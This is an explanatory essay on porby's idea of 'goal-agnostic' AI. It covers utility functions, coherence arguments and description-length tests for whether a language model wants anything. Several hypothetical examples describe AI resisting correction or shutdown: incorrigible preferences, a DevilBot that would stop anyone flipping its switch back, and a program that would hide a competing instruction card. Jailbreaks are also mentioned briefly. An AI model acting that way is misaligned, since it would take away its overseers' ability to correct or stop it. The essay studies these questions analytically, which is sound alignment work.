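# Goal-Agnostic AI Systems and What It Means for an AI to Want Something

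## The question and the concepts it needs

A goal-agnostic AI system has no preference about the outside world that it keeps regardless of the input it receives. This sense of the term comes from a long post called *FAQ* (2023) by porby, a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong. The best candidates so far are language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, particularly before a company turns them into assistants. Many of the best-known arguments that AI is dangerous assume a machine that wants something, pursues it with great skill and harms whatever is in its way. If a very capable system wanted nothing, those arguments would need a different premise. In the post, porby hopes that people could get a great deal of capability out of such a system without first having to give a powerful goal-seeking machine exactly the right goal.

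People disagree about whether such a system really wants nothing, partly because they disagree about what "want" means. Suppose someone gives a language model the unfinished record of a chess game between two grandmasters and plays one side against it. The model defends its king, recovers from surprises and wins. One observer concludes that it wanted to win, because its moves led back toward checkmate wherever the opponent pushed the game. Another concludes that it wanted nothing, because it was continuing a document in a likely way and would have blundered just as readily if the names at the top had belonged to two beginners. The observers agree about every move on the board but disagree about what it takes to want something. If they also agree about what the model would do with any other names at the top, no further game could settle the matter.

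### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a ranking of one outcome above another. A commuter who always takes the train when the bus costs the same and arrives at the same time prefers the train. Economists usually infer preferences from choices in this way, without considering feelings, but in ordinary talk most people mean a feeling too. This difference causes some of the confusion about what "want" means.

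A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. The mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s when such numbers can account for choices under uncertainty. They imposed four conditions on the chooser:

- For any two options, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent (completeness).
- The ranking does not run in a circle (transitivity).
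- If one option lies between a better and a worse one, some gamble on the better and the worse is exactly as good as the middle option (continuity).
- Mixing the same third possibility into two options, with the same probability, does not change which of them is better (independence).

If the choices meet all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the chooser always picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's utility times its probability.

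If someone likes a bicycle best, a watch next and a book least, we can set *u*(bicycle) = 1 and *u*(book) = 0. If she is indifferent between the watch for certain and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the bicycle and a 30 percent chance of the book, then *u*(watch) = 0.7. A coin flip between the bicycle and the book is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, so she should choose the watch over the coin flip. She doesn't need to do any arithmetic for this to hold, because the theorem derives the numbers from her choices, however she makes them.

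The condition against circular preferences has a well-known defense. Suppose a man prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and that he holds A. A trader offers him C in exchange for A and a penny, and he accepts. He then pays a penny to trade C for B, and another to trade B for A. He now holds A again but has lost three cents, and the trader can repeat the cycle. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, generalized the argument in episode 15 of the podcast AXRP (2022). He said that if a system makes trades and nobody can pump money out of it, it is an expected-utility maximizer. He then pointed out that nobody can pump money out of an ideal financial market either, yet there may be no single utility function that describes the market as a whole. So the step from "nobody can exploit it" to "it maximizes something" needs further assumptions.

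The theorem also leaves open what counts as an outcome, and porby's idea depends on that freedom. A language model can write one story in which the hero gets rich and another in which he goes broke. This behavior is inconsistent if it is read as a ranking of amounts of money. porby's *One path to coherence conditionalization* instead describes it as a ranking of outputs given inputs, in which each continuation ranks highest for its own prompt, and the inconsistency disappears. The man with circular preferences can be described in the same way. If "hand over A and a penny when someone offers C" gets the top score, and so do his other two trades, then he is maximizing that score even as he keeps losing pennies. A footnote in porby's post suggests that such an agent secretly likes losing them.

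Any system can be described as maximizing some utility function. A rock, for example, maximizes one that assigns the highest value to lying still. So finding a utility function that fits a system doesn't establish whether the system wants anything. It matters which functions fit and how contrived they have to be.

### Optimizers and means to an end

An optimizer is a process that searches through options for one that scores well on some measure. A route planner that compares thousands of ways across a city and returns the fastest is an optimizer. The procedure that trains a neural network is also an optimizer, because it repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its error. The product of a search doesn't have to be an optimizer itself. For example, engineers can use software to search through thousands of wing shapes, but the resulting wing doesn't search for anything. A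 trained network might or might not do its own searching. In the *FAQ*, porby expects a strong text predictor to contain a good deal of internal optimization, all of it used for prediction, and he distinguishes this from a system that directly optimizes for some state of the world.

Behavior is instrumental when it is a means to something else, as when someone buys a train ticket in order to travel. This matters in arguments about AI risk because some means, such as money, computing power and not being switched off, help with nearly any goal.

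In *Instrumentality makes agents agenty*, porby uses "instrumentality" for the degree to which a model takes steps of this kind. A game-playing program may have to make thousands of moves before it receives any reward, so nearly everything it learns to do is an intermediate step. A text predictor is scored immediately on each prediction and has no apparent reason to do anything now to get a better score later. As porby puts it, "the action is the goal". He thinks this is why a chess engine strikes people as an agent and a raw text predictor mostly doesn't, although one can write down a utility function for both. He concedes that the boundary isn't sharp, because producing a single prediction takes many internal steps, some of which must be means to later ones, and he sees no deep difference in kind between those and steps out in the world. His reassurance was that the models of the time had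 little room for long plans inside a single prediction, but this is an empirical guess about scale and could be wrong for larger or differently built models.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Ordinary software then draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Repeating these steps produces a whole page.

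The prompt is the text that someone supplies at the start. It conditions the model, meaning that it narrows down what is likely to follow. If one in a thousand documents in the training data is a chess record, a good predictor with an empty prompt should produce chess about one time in a thousand. If the prompt contains twenty moves of a game, the predictor should produce chess almost every time.

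A short prompt can greatly narrow the range of likely continuations. In an example from the *FAQ*, Alice complains to Bob that her professor thinks her laser gun is unsuitable for the Collegiate Science Fair. Bob sympathizes, and the text stops where Alice is about to speak. More about the laser gun is a likely continuation. A string of random symbols is very unlikely, and so is a conversation in which Bob tries to hide that he is a prairie dog. The model has to work out from a few lines what sort of document this is and what sort of person Alice is, because nobody wrote a rule to exclude the prairie dog. Alice is a character, the speaker whose words the model produces under that prompt (some authors say "simulacrum").

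A condition can be a number as well as ordinary prose. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby treats every token of the input as a condition on the output, and he points to decision transformers, models whose input includes a number for the reward still to come. In chess, that number works roughly like a skill setting. The model predicts the moves of a strong player when the number is high and those of a weak player when it is low. A program built only to win has no such setting. This difference impresses the observer who thinks the model wanted nothing in the chess game.

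### Two kinds of training

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict each next token in an enormous amount of existing text. The training procedure penalizes the model at every token, and the penalty is larger when the model gave less probability to the token that actually came next. The penalty is usually the negative logarithm of that probability. If the text reads "the kettle is boiling" and the model gave "boiling" a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. With a probability of 0.01, it would be about 4.6. The text is already fixed, so the model's predictions cannot change what comes next.

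In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, such as a conversation, a game or a piece of code, and receives a score, often only at the end. Training then makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. The score may contain very little information about how to earn it. The *FAQ* gives the example of a simulated two-legged figure that gets 100 points if it ever passes a certain line and nothing otherwise. If a bug in the simulator lets the figure shoot sideways across the line at Mach 7, it earns the same 100 points as it would by walking. Adding partial credit for moving as people do rules out most of the strange solutions.

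This difference in how tightly the score constrains the model matters more than the name of the training method. A developer could train a text predictor by reinforcement learning, scoring each prediction as it is made, and in the limit should get an equivalent model, though the training would be less efficient.

Companies use both methods. They pretrain a model on text and then train it further, partly by reinforcement from human ratings, so that it reliably behaves as a helpful assistant. In *Using predictors in corrigible systems*, porby cites OpenAI's report on GPT-4, in which further training made the model's stated probabilities on a set of exam questions less accurate. This shows the model moving away from pure prediction, though porby did not take it as proof of goal-seeking. He suspected that further training might build in the assistant's values, which had previously depended on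 the prompt. In 2023 he judged that GPT-4 and Claude 2 had moved only slightly. Developers have since used reinforcement learning much more heavily, often on long tasks where success comes only after many steps, so applying his judgment to current systems would require new evidence.

### Where the phrase came from

Porby used the phrase "goal agnosticism" before writing the post that defines it. It appears in the title of a set of his early notes, though he has since said that he no longer endorses all of them. In other posts he wrote of an "ideal predictor", a model that only narrows its predictions to fit its input and has no stake in what those predictions turn out to be. He also wrote of "minimal instrumentality". *Implied "utilities" of simulators are broad, dense, and shallow* describes a minimally instrumental system as one whose values, in a loose sense of the word, are satisfied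 as soon as it gives the appropriate output, with nothing further to bring about in the world. The advantage of the broader label, "goal agnosticism", is that systems other than predictors could in principle have the property it names.

He wrote the *FAQ* after trying, with mixed success, to explain the idea in person at several conferences, and most of its questions come from an imaginary skeptic. In it he also says he is unhappy with his own term, "goal agnostic," because readers misunderstand it. Some picture an optimizer that can be given any goal. Others expect a system that could never behave as if it had a goal, so he has to explain that it could beat a person at chess and would seem to have preferences about the board while playing. Still others think the system is incomplete and will suddenly start pursuing a real goal if it is trained enough. On his account, the system already maximizes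 a utility function, one about its outputs, so there is no further goal for it to switch to. "Agnostic" describes this poorly, but the term has stuck.

In the comments under the *FAQ*, one reader asked whether a thermostat, too, wants nothing because it is goal agnostic, and whether anyone can want a state of the world that already exists. It is hard to answer either question without committing to some account of what wanting is. porby replied that he had been using "wanting" to imply a preference about the outside world, and that other people were free to use the word differently.

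If people are free to choose different accounts of wanting, then whether "a goal-agnostic system wants nothing" is true may depend on who says it. That leaves three questions: what porby's definition requires of a system, what it means for a system to want something, and what depends on the choice of account, particularly for the arguments that AI is dangerous.

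## What "goal agnostic" means, clause by clause

The *FAQ* defines goal agnosticism with two clauses, one about probability and one about preferences, and a system must satisfy both. Under the probability clause, randomly sampling the system's behavior must have only a negligible chance of drawing a "dangerously capable optimizing process with incorrigible preferences over external world states". External world states are possible states of things outside the system. Preferences are incorrigible when a system with them resists correction or shutdown.

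Under the preference clause, a goal-agnostic system must have no unconditional preferences about external world states, meaning preferences it keeps whatever input it gets. It must also be best described as a coherent agent, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, whose utility function has "positive terms only for the conditional mapping of input to output".

A system like this has no default reason to act on the world, porby argues, because it values its own output and has complete control over it. Money and computing power would not help it produce that output. The word "default" qualifies the claim, because starting the system doesn't by itself create an optimizer that acts on the world, but a particular input still might.

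Whether a system is goal agnostic depends on what it does, regardless of how it does it. When a commenter asked about a model that only wants to look goal agnostic, porby answered that if it behaves in a goal-agnostic way in all circumstances, then it is goal agnostic, and the wanting is an implementation detail. That condition is hard to verify, since nobody can try every input.

### How small and how strict

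In a footnote, porby explains that by "negligible" he means something like the chance of guessing a block of text from its SHA256 hash, not 0.1 percent. SHA256 is a standard function that turns any text into a string of 256 bits, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string. A blind guess at the text has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of even producing the same string.

This clause allows some odd samples. A story about someone deciding what to have for lunch is acceptable. A sample so detailed that it amounts to a human mind making that decision is barely acceptable, although porby notes that it would take extreme capability and raise major ethical problems, and he advises against using a system that does this often. A genius bent on destroying the world is not acceptable.

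porby treats the ban as all-or-nothing and most of the rest as a matter of degree. "Negligible" isn't a single number, so one system can satisfy the probability clause by a wider margin than another. Systems also differ in how much work it takes to get a dangerous agent out of them on purpose, and the definition sets no minimum. He expects that someone could build a system that meets the definition and is still extremely fragile and dangerous to use, though he sees no reason why anyone would. Other systems break the ban harmlessly. If a predictor of all human behavior picked up the few moderate goals that literally every human endorses, it wouldn't be strictly goal agnostic, and porby would be fine with that. So the definition doesn't sort systems into safe and unsafe.

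### Three things a utility function can score

Suppose a small program steers a robot along a row of ten tiles. The program can output left, right or stay. Its input is the number of the robot's tile and a card that someone holds up to the camera. The robot's position is part of the outside world, because the program controls only its own output and a wheel can jam.

One version of the program, the letter program, reads a card showing L, R or S and outputs that move. Its utility function, u(x, y), scores output y given input x. The score is 1 if y is the move on the card and 0 otherwise. If the wheel jams and the robot doesn't move, the program still scores 1.

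The number program takes as input a card showing a number from 1 to 10 and steers the robot toward the tile with that number. Its function v_x(s) gives each state s of the world a value that depends on the input x. When the card shows 4, states with the robot on tile 4 have value 1 and all others have value 0. When the card shows 9, the states with value 1 are those with the robot on tile 9.

The tile-7 program ignores the cards and always heads for tile 7. Its function is v(s), with no x, because the value it assigns to each state doesn't depend on the card.

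| Function | What it scores | Example | Has an unconditional preference about the world? | Scores only the mapping of input to output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u(x, y) | an output, given an input | letter program | no | yes |
| v_x(s) | a state of the world, by a standard that changes with the input | number program | no | no |
| v(s) | a state of the world, by one fixed standard | tile-7 program | yes | no |

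Two experiments tell the programs apart. If someone moves the robot back three tiles, the number program and the tile-7 program both steer it forward again, while the letter program keeps outputting whatever the card shows. If someone changes the card, the tile-7 program carries on as before.

The function u has to score each output separately. If the letter program added up its scores over time, it could get a higher total by keeping its camera clean and its battery full, so its total would depend on the state of the world.

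People and animals fit the table less neatly. The LessWrong post *Contra "Strong Coherence"* uses "strong coherence" for roughly the v(s) case, in which a system picks its actions to maximize a single fixed utility function over states. It suggests, as low-confidence speculation, that people and animals instead have values that influence their decisions in context, which is closer to v_x(s). If human values were entirely contextual, humans would pass porby's ban, but porby says flatly that humans are not goal agnostic. He is probably right, because even someone whose values changed with context would presumably prefer, in every context, not to be burned.

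### An optimizer with a replaceable goal

Many readers take "goal agnostic" to mean an optimizer that will accept any goal, and the number program is a small example of one. The *FAQ* answers this reading with "Nope!" A goal-agnostic system in porby's sense does not directly optimize for any goal about the outside world, whereas the number program does so as soon as someone shows it a card.

The comments make this line a little less clear. One reader proposed a system built around a tree search, a procedure that explores possible sequences of actions and scores where they lead. The user would supply the scoring function, and until then the system wouldn't favor any outcome. porby replied that a version of this could qualify if further constraints on its parts made bad behavior negligibly likely by default. He also noted that such a system works on world states from the start, which a raw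 language model doesn't. A replaceable goal therefore doesn't violate the ban, but whether the system qualifies depends on how strictly one reads the mapping-only rule and how many of the possible goals would be dangerous.

### InertBot and DevilBot

porby's own first example is deliberately terrible. InertBot does nothing. DevilBot tries to output whatever leads to the worst possible outcomes. Someone wires them into a single system with a switch, so that InertBot runs when the switch is on the left and DevilBot runs when it is on the right.

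With the switch on the left, the system assigns every state of the world the same value, v_left(s) = 0. With the switch on the right, v_right(s) increases as the world gets worse. No ranking of world states holds in both positions, so the combined system has no unconditional preferences and satisfies the ban on them. But on a natural reading it breaks the mapping-only rule, because the obvious way to explain its outputs with the switch on the right is by the disasters they lead to.

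porby doesn't use the mapping-only rule to reject it. He calls the combined system technically goal agnostic under a weakened definition that leaves out the probability clause, and he uses the example to show why he needs that clause. A random setting of a two-way switch produces DevilBot half the time.

The example also shows how dangerous a conditional preference can be. As porby points out, once someone flips the switch to DevilBot, DevilBot probably won't let anyone flip it back. A sufficiently clever number program would have the same incentive on a smaller scale. While card 4 is up, it does better by card 4's standard if it keeps card 9 away from the camera until the robot arrives. The letter program gains nothing by interfering with the cards.

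porby pictures a broad language model as a switch with 10⁵⁰⁰ positions, only one of which gives DevilBot. To land on that position, the model has to produce sequences that amount to a DevilBot, not just write some text about one. He puts the odds of this happening by accident at "around the same" as the odds of getting a perfectly benevolent AngelBot, though he would use that phrase here even for a difference of 30 orders of magnitude.

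These odds assume random sampling, but people don't choose prompts at random. With the 50,257-token vocabulary from one of the *FAQ*'s examples, 107 tokens can form more than 10⁵⁰⁰ different prompts, so in principle a single paragraph could set the switch to any of its positions. Random sampling would almost never hit the bad position, but someone who knew the right paragraph could type it in a minute. porby accepts this, and says that finding the setting would take effort and that misuse, deliberate or accidental, remains an extreme concern.

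### A preference that loses is still there

Another commenter proposed an AI that is curious about what people will freely choose next and feels something like nausea at any action that looks like experimenting on them. porby thought it would probably fail the definition, because a system that avoids experimenting on people even when prompted to expresses a preference about the world. The commenter objected that the nausea was not unconditional, since the system could decide to act despite it.

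porby answered with food. Suppose he dislikes bread (−1), likes cheese (100) and likes garlic a great deal (1,000). If someone offers him garlic bread or cheese, he compares 1,000 − 1 = 999 with 100 and takes the garlic bread. He still dislikes bread. His liking for garlic outweighed the dislike without removing it. (A footnote adds that the dislike of bread is "utterly false for the record".)

His dislike of bread is unconditional if, under every input, he prefers going without bread when everything else is equal. For example, if he is offered garlic with bread or the same garlic without it, he compares 999 with 1,000 and leaves the bread. Writing his values as a sum, v(s) + w_x(s), with the permanent dislike in the first term and everything that depends on the situation in the second, is a weaker test because any v_x(s) can be written this way. One can pick an arbitrary v(s), subtract it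 from v_x(s), and call the remainder w_x(s).

The same commenter asked porby whether he would be goal agnostic if he were a digital brain whose boss halted and restarted him whenever his preferences got in the way. Porby said no, because the boss would only be overriding his preferences. He said the combined system of himself and the boss wouldn't be goal agnostic either, because its behavior would still express his preferences, filtered through the boss's.

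This makes the ban strict. A developer who trains a model to be permanently averse to harming people has broken it, even if other instructions usually override that aversion. porby says not all violations lead to doom, but "even prosocial deviations from goal agnosticism are still deviations".

### Descriptions that fit everything

The word "described" causes trouble in both halves of the preference clause, because descriptions are cheap.

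The mapping-only rule would make everything goal agnostic if a system could meet it just by being describable as maximizing a function of inputs and outputs. Any system maximizes the function u(x, y) that is 1 if y is the output it actually gives for x and 0 otherwise, just as a rock maximizes a function that favors lying still. This is true of both DevilBot and the tile-7 program. The tile-7 program's function is 1 for going right on tile 3 and 1 for going left on tile 9, and it assigns no value to tile 7 itself.

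The imaginary skeptic in the *FAQ* raises this objection, and porby agrees. He says that being able to describe a system without mentioning world states doesn't prove it is goal agnostic. But if one cannot describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world, then it is at least weakly goal agnostic. His example is a predictor that has learned to predict what one particular person would do in every situation. One can describe its behavior as a mapping from situations to actions. But the person has unconditional preferences about the world, and a system that always acts as she would has them too, so the predictor isn't goal agnostic.

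This reply depends entirely on the ban, which faces the opposite problem. In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* that one can always construct a utility function for an agent from its whole policy, meaning what it would do after any possible history of the world. Let U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. The agent gets 1 at every step, and any other policy gets less.

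Shah was responding to the argument that a very intelligent system will avoid exploitable inconsistencies, will therefore look like an expected-utility maximizer, and will therefore be dangerous. He replied that the last step doesn't follow, since even a robot that only twitches looks like a maximizer.

His construction could also undermine porby's definition. U doesn't change with the input, because each input is already part of the history, so the preferences it describes are unconditional. If "external world states" may include whole histories, then every system, even a rock, can be described as unconditionally preferring the histories in which it does what it does. No system could then satisfy "cannot be described as having unconditional preferences", so none would be goal agnostic.

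Limiting world states to snapshots of the world at one moment doesn't help the definition much, because snapshots can contain records. If the twitching robot prints each of its moves on a paper tape, then "the tape shows the moves that this robot makes" is a fact about the world at a single moment, and the robot can be described as wanting the tape to look like that. Shah says that the theorem about utility functions becomes more interesting for snapshots, but he sees no reason to assume that an AI system's utility function must be about them.

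People who disagreed with Shah's conclusion mostly didn't dispute the construction. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument technically sound but says that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the pressure to be consistent does push systems toward goals. The research group AI Impacts gives an example on its page *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* A creature is indifferent to buying a red ball at any price from ten to fifteen blue balls, which leaves it open to exploitation. It could become consistent by settling on a price of exactly twelve, or by developing a strong desire to get blue, red, blue, red, red, blue in that order. The first is more likely because a fixed price is a much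 simpler thing to want.

Shah's post also relies on simplicity. He expects a system that maximizes a written-out utility function to be goal-directed most of the time, because a function that someone can write out must be fairly simple. In a footnote, porby explains that "best described" means the conditional utility function is one of the simplest ways to describe the agent. Without a simplicity standard, every system would satisfy the mapping-only rule and also violate the ban. The ban therefore has to mean that no *good, short* description of the system gives it an unconditional preference about the world.

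### Counting bits on ten tiles

The tile-7 program is small enough for the comparison to be done by hand. Its complete behavior is: go right on tiles 1 to 6, stay on tile 7, go left on tiles 8 to 10. A table that lists one of three moves for each of ten tiles can take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 forms, and picking out one of them takes log₂ 59,049, or about 15.8 bits. (A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so 15.8 bits is a little under sixteen such questions.)

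The other way to describe the program is "go to tile 7". Naming one tile out of ten takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. The description also needs the rule "go there", which turns a target into a move on each tile. The rule adds some length, but it is the same for every target and every tile, so it needs to be counted only once. Leaving the rule out, this description is about 12.5 bits shorter than the full table. Only ten of the 59,049 possible tables lead the program to a single tile from everywhere, so a table filled in at random would do so about once in 5,900 tries.

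Statisticians call this way of choosing between descriptions minimum description length. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) summarizes it as balancing a model's complexity against the length of the description of the observations when using that model. For the robot, the model is the target plus the rule, and the description only has to add the actions that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a fault makes the robot stay put on tile 3. Naming the faulty tile takes another 3.3 bits, and specifying which of the two wrong moves the robot makes there takes 1 more. The total is about 7.6 bits plus the rule, so "it heads for tile 7, except on tile 3" may still be shorter than the table. With five faulty tiles, the target and the list of faults take about 16.3 bits even without the rule, and the table is shorter. For a twitching robot with random moves in its table, naming any target will usually waste bits.

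For the number program, no single tile gives a short description of what it does under all ten cards. Yet "go to the tile on the card" is very short, and it mentions a place in the world. The comparison can therefore separate v_x(s) from v(s), because the short description needs a target in both cases, but the number program's target has to come from the input.

The savings grow with the size of the world. On a thousand tiles, a full table takes about 1,585 bits and a target about 10. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, stress that description length depends on the language of the description. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, the number of bits needed to explain one language in terms of the other, but this constant can be arbitrarily large. Someone could rig a language so that a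 favored description is just "0". A slightly unusual language is enough to wipe out the saving of 12.5 bits on ten tiles, but wiping out the saving on a thousand tiles would take a heavily rigged one.

### What a short description leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann also raise a more serious difficulty. They study how a machine could infer what people want from what they do, when people are not fully rational. They split any policy into a reward function, which specifies what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, such as one that ignores the reward function and always outputs the policy.

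Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't rule out these silly pairs. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a description. Running a pair's planner on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The silly pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are close to this minimum. In one of them, the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever action the policy takes.

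That reward function is the conditional score u(x, y) again. If Armstrong and Mindermann are right, it is among the simplest descriptions of every system, including DevilBot, and porby's footnote, read literally, excludes nothing. The ten tiles show how this can happen. The shortest way to write the tile-7 program's conditional score is "1 for the move that leads toward tile 7, 0 otherwise", which is shorter than the 15.8-bit table. This rule still refers to the target, even though the function formally scores only outputs.

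The ban has the same problem in reverse. We could add the statement "it wants to be on tile 2" to the twitching robot's table, along with a planner that ignores what the robot wants. The resulting description would be only a few bits longer than the table. Counting the statement as a preference would be absurd, because deleting it shortens the description without changing the behavior described.

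A workable definition therefore has to specify a reasonably competent planner in advance, such as "go there", and count a target as a goal only if naming it makes the whole description shorter. But Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A system that pursues a goal in a systematically foolish way might also look as if it had none, because the competent planner would mispredict so many of its moves.

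"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" shows that a reward and its exact opposite can fit the same behavior with similar simplicity. A robot that always runs away from tile 7 may hate the tile, or it may love the tile and do the opposite of whatever would get it there. This is a serious problem for someone trying to serve the robot's wishes, who needs to know which reward is the true one. It is a smaller problem for porby, whose ban depends only on whether the robot has some such preference, and it has one in either case.

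It is also hard to say exactly what a target is. If tile 7 has a charging socket on it, the robot could be heading for the tile or for the socket. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes an experiment that psychologists use for cases like this. After a rat has learned its way to water in a maze, the experimenter moves the water. If the rat soon stops going to the old place, it had a goal, and if it keeps going there, it had a habit. Moving the socket to tile 3 would similarly test whether the robot was heading for the tile or the socket. We can't tell from the original ten-tile table, because it includes no situation in which the socket is somewhere other than tile 7.

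Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think this problem has no general solution. Someone trying to win a tennis match may be trying to win by a certain margin or in under a certain time, and each added condition gives a slightly different goal that fits most of the same behavior. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective, measurable property and indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. In a related result, *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) shows mathematically that several combinations of goals and beliefs can make the same behavior optimal. For example, the robot may want the socket and believe it is on tile 7, or want tile 7 for its own sake.

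If they are right, calling a system "goal agnostic" is also partly a claim about which descriptions fit it. But the ambiguity matters less when denying that a system is goal agnostic than when asserting that it has a particular goal. Showing that a system wants the socket requires ruling out that it wants the tile, while showing that it is not goal agnostic only requires finding that some such goal, whichever it is, shortens the description under every input.

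### Would a target shorten the description of a text predictor?

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) measures a goal's complexity by the length of its shortest description, and treats that length as effectively zero when there is no goal. If porby is right, a full description of what an ideal text predictor does would be enormous, but the part that names a target in the world would be empty.

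Suppose that 90 percent of a predictor's romances end happily but only 10 percent of its tragedies do, as in the books it learned from. Someone proposes that the predictor aims for happy endings, and describes it as writing them 90 percent of the time in every genre. This description fits the romances. For the tragedies, it needs corrections of about 2.5 extra bits per story on average, because it treats the usual ending as rare. Naming the target takes few bits, but after a thousand tragedies the corrections add up to about 2,500. The proposer can add "except in tragedies", but then the preference depends on the input and is no longer unconditional.

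The same thing should happen to most targets one can think of, as long as the training text is varied enough to contain the opposite of nearly everything. Whether training produces a predictor this faithful to its data is a separate question. Rajcic and Søgaard also object that attempts to detect goals assume one can list them. Nobody can check every possible target, so a search that finds no shared target has covered only the ones somebody thought to try.

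The candidate description "it wants each page to end up with a likely continuation" does fit every prompt. It is short, and it refers to something in the outside world, the page. But it may only restate the mapping-only description, as with the twitching robot and its paper tape. Finding out would require checking whether the system does anything about the page beyond giving its output, such as repairing it after someone has spoiled it or choosing words that make the rest of it easier to predict.

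A model trained to be an assistant is a harder case. "It tries to leave the user helped" would probably shorten the description of what such a model does under a very wide range of prompts. porby mentions exceptions such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its rules, and glitch tokens, which are rare tokens that make it behave strangely. He takes them as a sign that the assistant's values "aren't truly unconditional", though he concedes that the character covers a lot of space. If the ban is all-or-nothing, a few exceptions are enough for the model to pass. If we count bits instead, the model is much more like the robot that heads for tile 7 except when it is on tile 3.

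## What it could mean for an AI system to want something

A trained assistant is hard to classify partly because nobody has settled how many exceptions a preference can have and still count as unconditional. Deciding whether the assistant wants anything also takes an account of wanting, and philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several that disagree. We can compare seven of them on the same five cases:

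- a rock
- a heating controller that turns a heater on below 20 degrees and off above it, with no dial to change the setting
- a language model that has had only pretraining
- a language model that a company has also trained by reinforcement to finish long tasks, such as repairing software, and whose network no longer changes
- a person

Nearly everyone would say that the person wants things and the rock doesn't, so an account of wanting that got either case wrong would be hard to defend. People disagree about the three cases in between.

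### A preference about the outside world

porby reserves "wanting" for systems with some preference about the outside world, because he finds it odd to say a system is "wanting X" when this is no different from its "being X". If a text predictor wants to output likely text only in the sense that it does output likely text, the word "wants" adds nothing. A room, by contrast, can be colder than 20 degrees, and the controller then runs the heater until it isn't. The test is the one from the ten tiles: does naming a target in the world give a shorter description of what the system does?

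Whether a system wants something can depend on what counts as part of the system. porby told a commenter that a thermostat is goal agnostic, though in an uninteresting way, but that "thermostat with temperature set to 72" is not. An ordinary thermostat has no target temperature until someone sets the dial. If the setting counts as part of the system, the system has the same target whatever else happens. The controller in the list has no dial, so on porby's usage it wants the room at 20 degrees. Similarly, a language model together with a prompt about winning at chess may want something that the model alone doesn't.

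This usage fits arguments about danger better than it fits ordinary speech. Someone trying to remember a tune wants a change in her own mind, and it would be strange to say that she doesn't really want it because the change isn't outside her.

### The blender that fetches its own apples

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, defines wanting by how a system behaves and deliberately ignores what is inside it. In *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, he says that an AI wants an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it causes that outcome from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles.

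Soares uses the example of a blender, which he paraphrases from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Nobody says that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out some oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people would start to talk about its goals, and they wouldn't need to look inside it first. Soares does not claim that anything inside such a machine resembles a human feeling of desire.

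The account is useful because it concerns what someone dealing with the machine most needs to know. If you want to keep your apples, whether a closed pantry door will stop the blender matters much more than how the blender represents apples. Soares also treats this kind of wanting as a matter of degree, so he doesn't have to find the exact moment a machine starts to want things. He also argues that skill at long tasks and wanting go together, but one can accept his definition without accepting that claim.

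It is unclear how many obstacles a system must overcome before we can say it wants something. The heating controller can hold the temperature steady on a cold night, with a window open, or with a room full of guests. But if someone unplugs the heater, the controller keeps sending the "on" signal. Even a rock in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it up the side, although a pebble in its path can stop it.

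An observer can also easily misidentify the outcome a system wants. Soares imagines aliens who watch early humans and conclude that humans are trying to pass on as many of their genes as possible. Then humans invent birth control, which shows that they wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. The aliens could not have learned this from behavior alone until the circumstances changed. A reviewer commented under the post that an AI might want a distant outcome in the behaviorist sense and yet be built so that it never sees turning on its makers as a good option, even in unfamiliar situations. Two systems with the same record of overcoming obstacles could therefore behave very differently when they meet a new one.

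### Desires that make behavior predictable

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has desires if we can predict its behavior well by treating it as having beliefs and desires. He called this way of predicting the intentional stance. For example, it is more practical to predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it knows the rules and wants to win than by studying its physics or its program. Dennett also discussed a lectern, which one could describe as wanting to stay where it is. That description is useless because we can already predict without it that the lectern will stay put.

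Philosophers call the general view interpretationism. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) describes it as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behavior well. The paper emphasizes that very simple creatures can qualify. Unlike Soares's view, interpretationism doesn't require a system to succeed at getting what it wants. Someone who buys a lottery ticket every week for forty years and never wins is still easy to predict if we assume she wants the money.

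The best argument for interpretationism is that we already use it on each other. We normally conclude that a friend wants lunch without examining the friend's brain. Anyone who requires more evidence before saying that a machine wants something needs a reason for treating the two cases differently.

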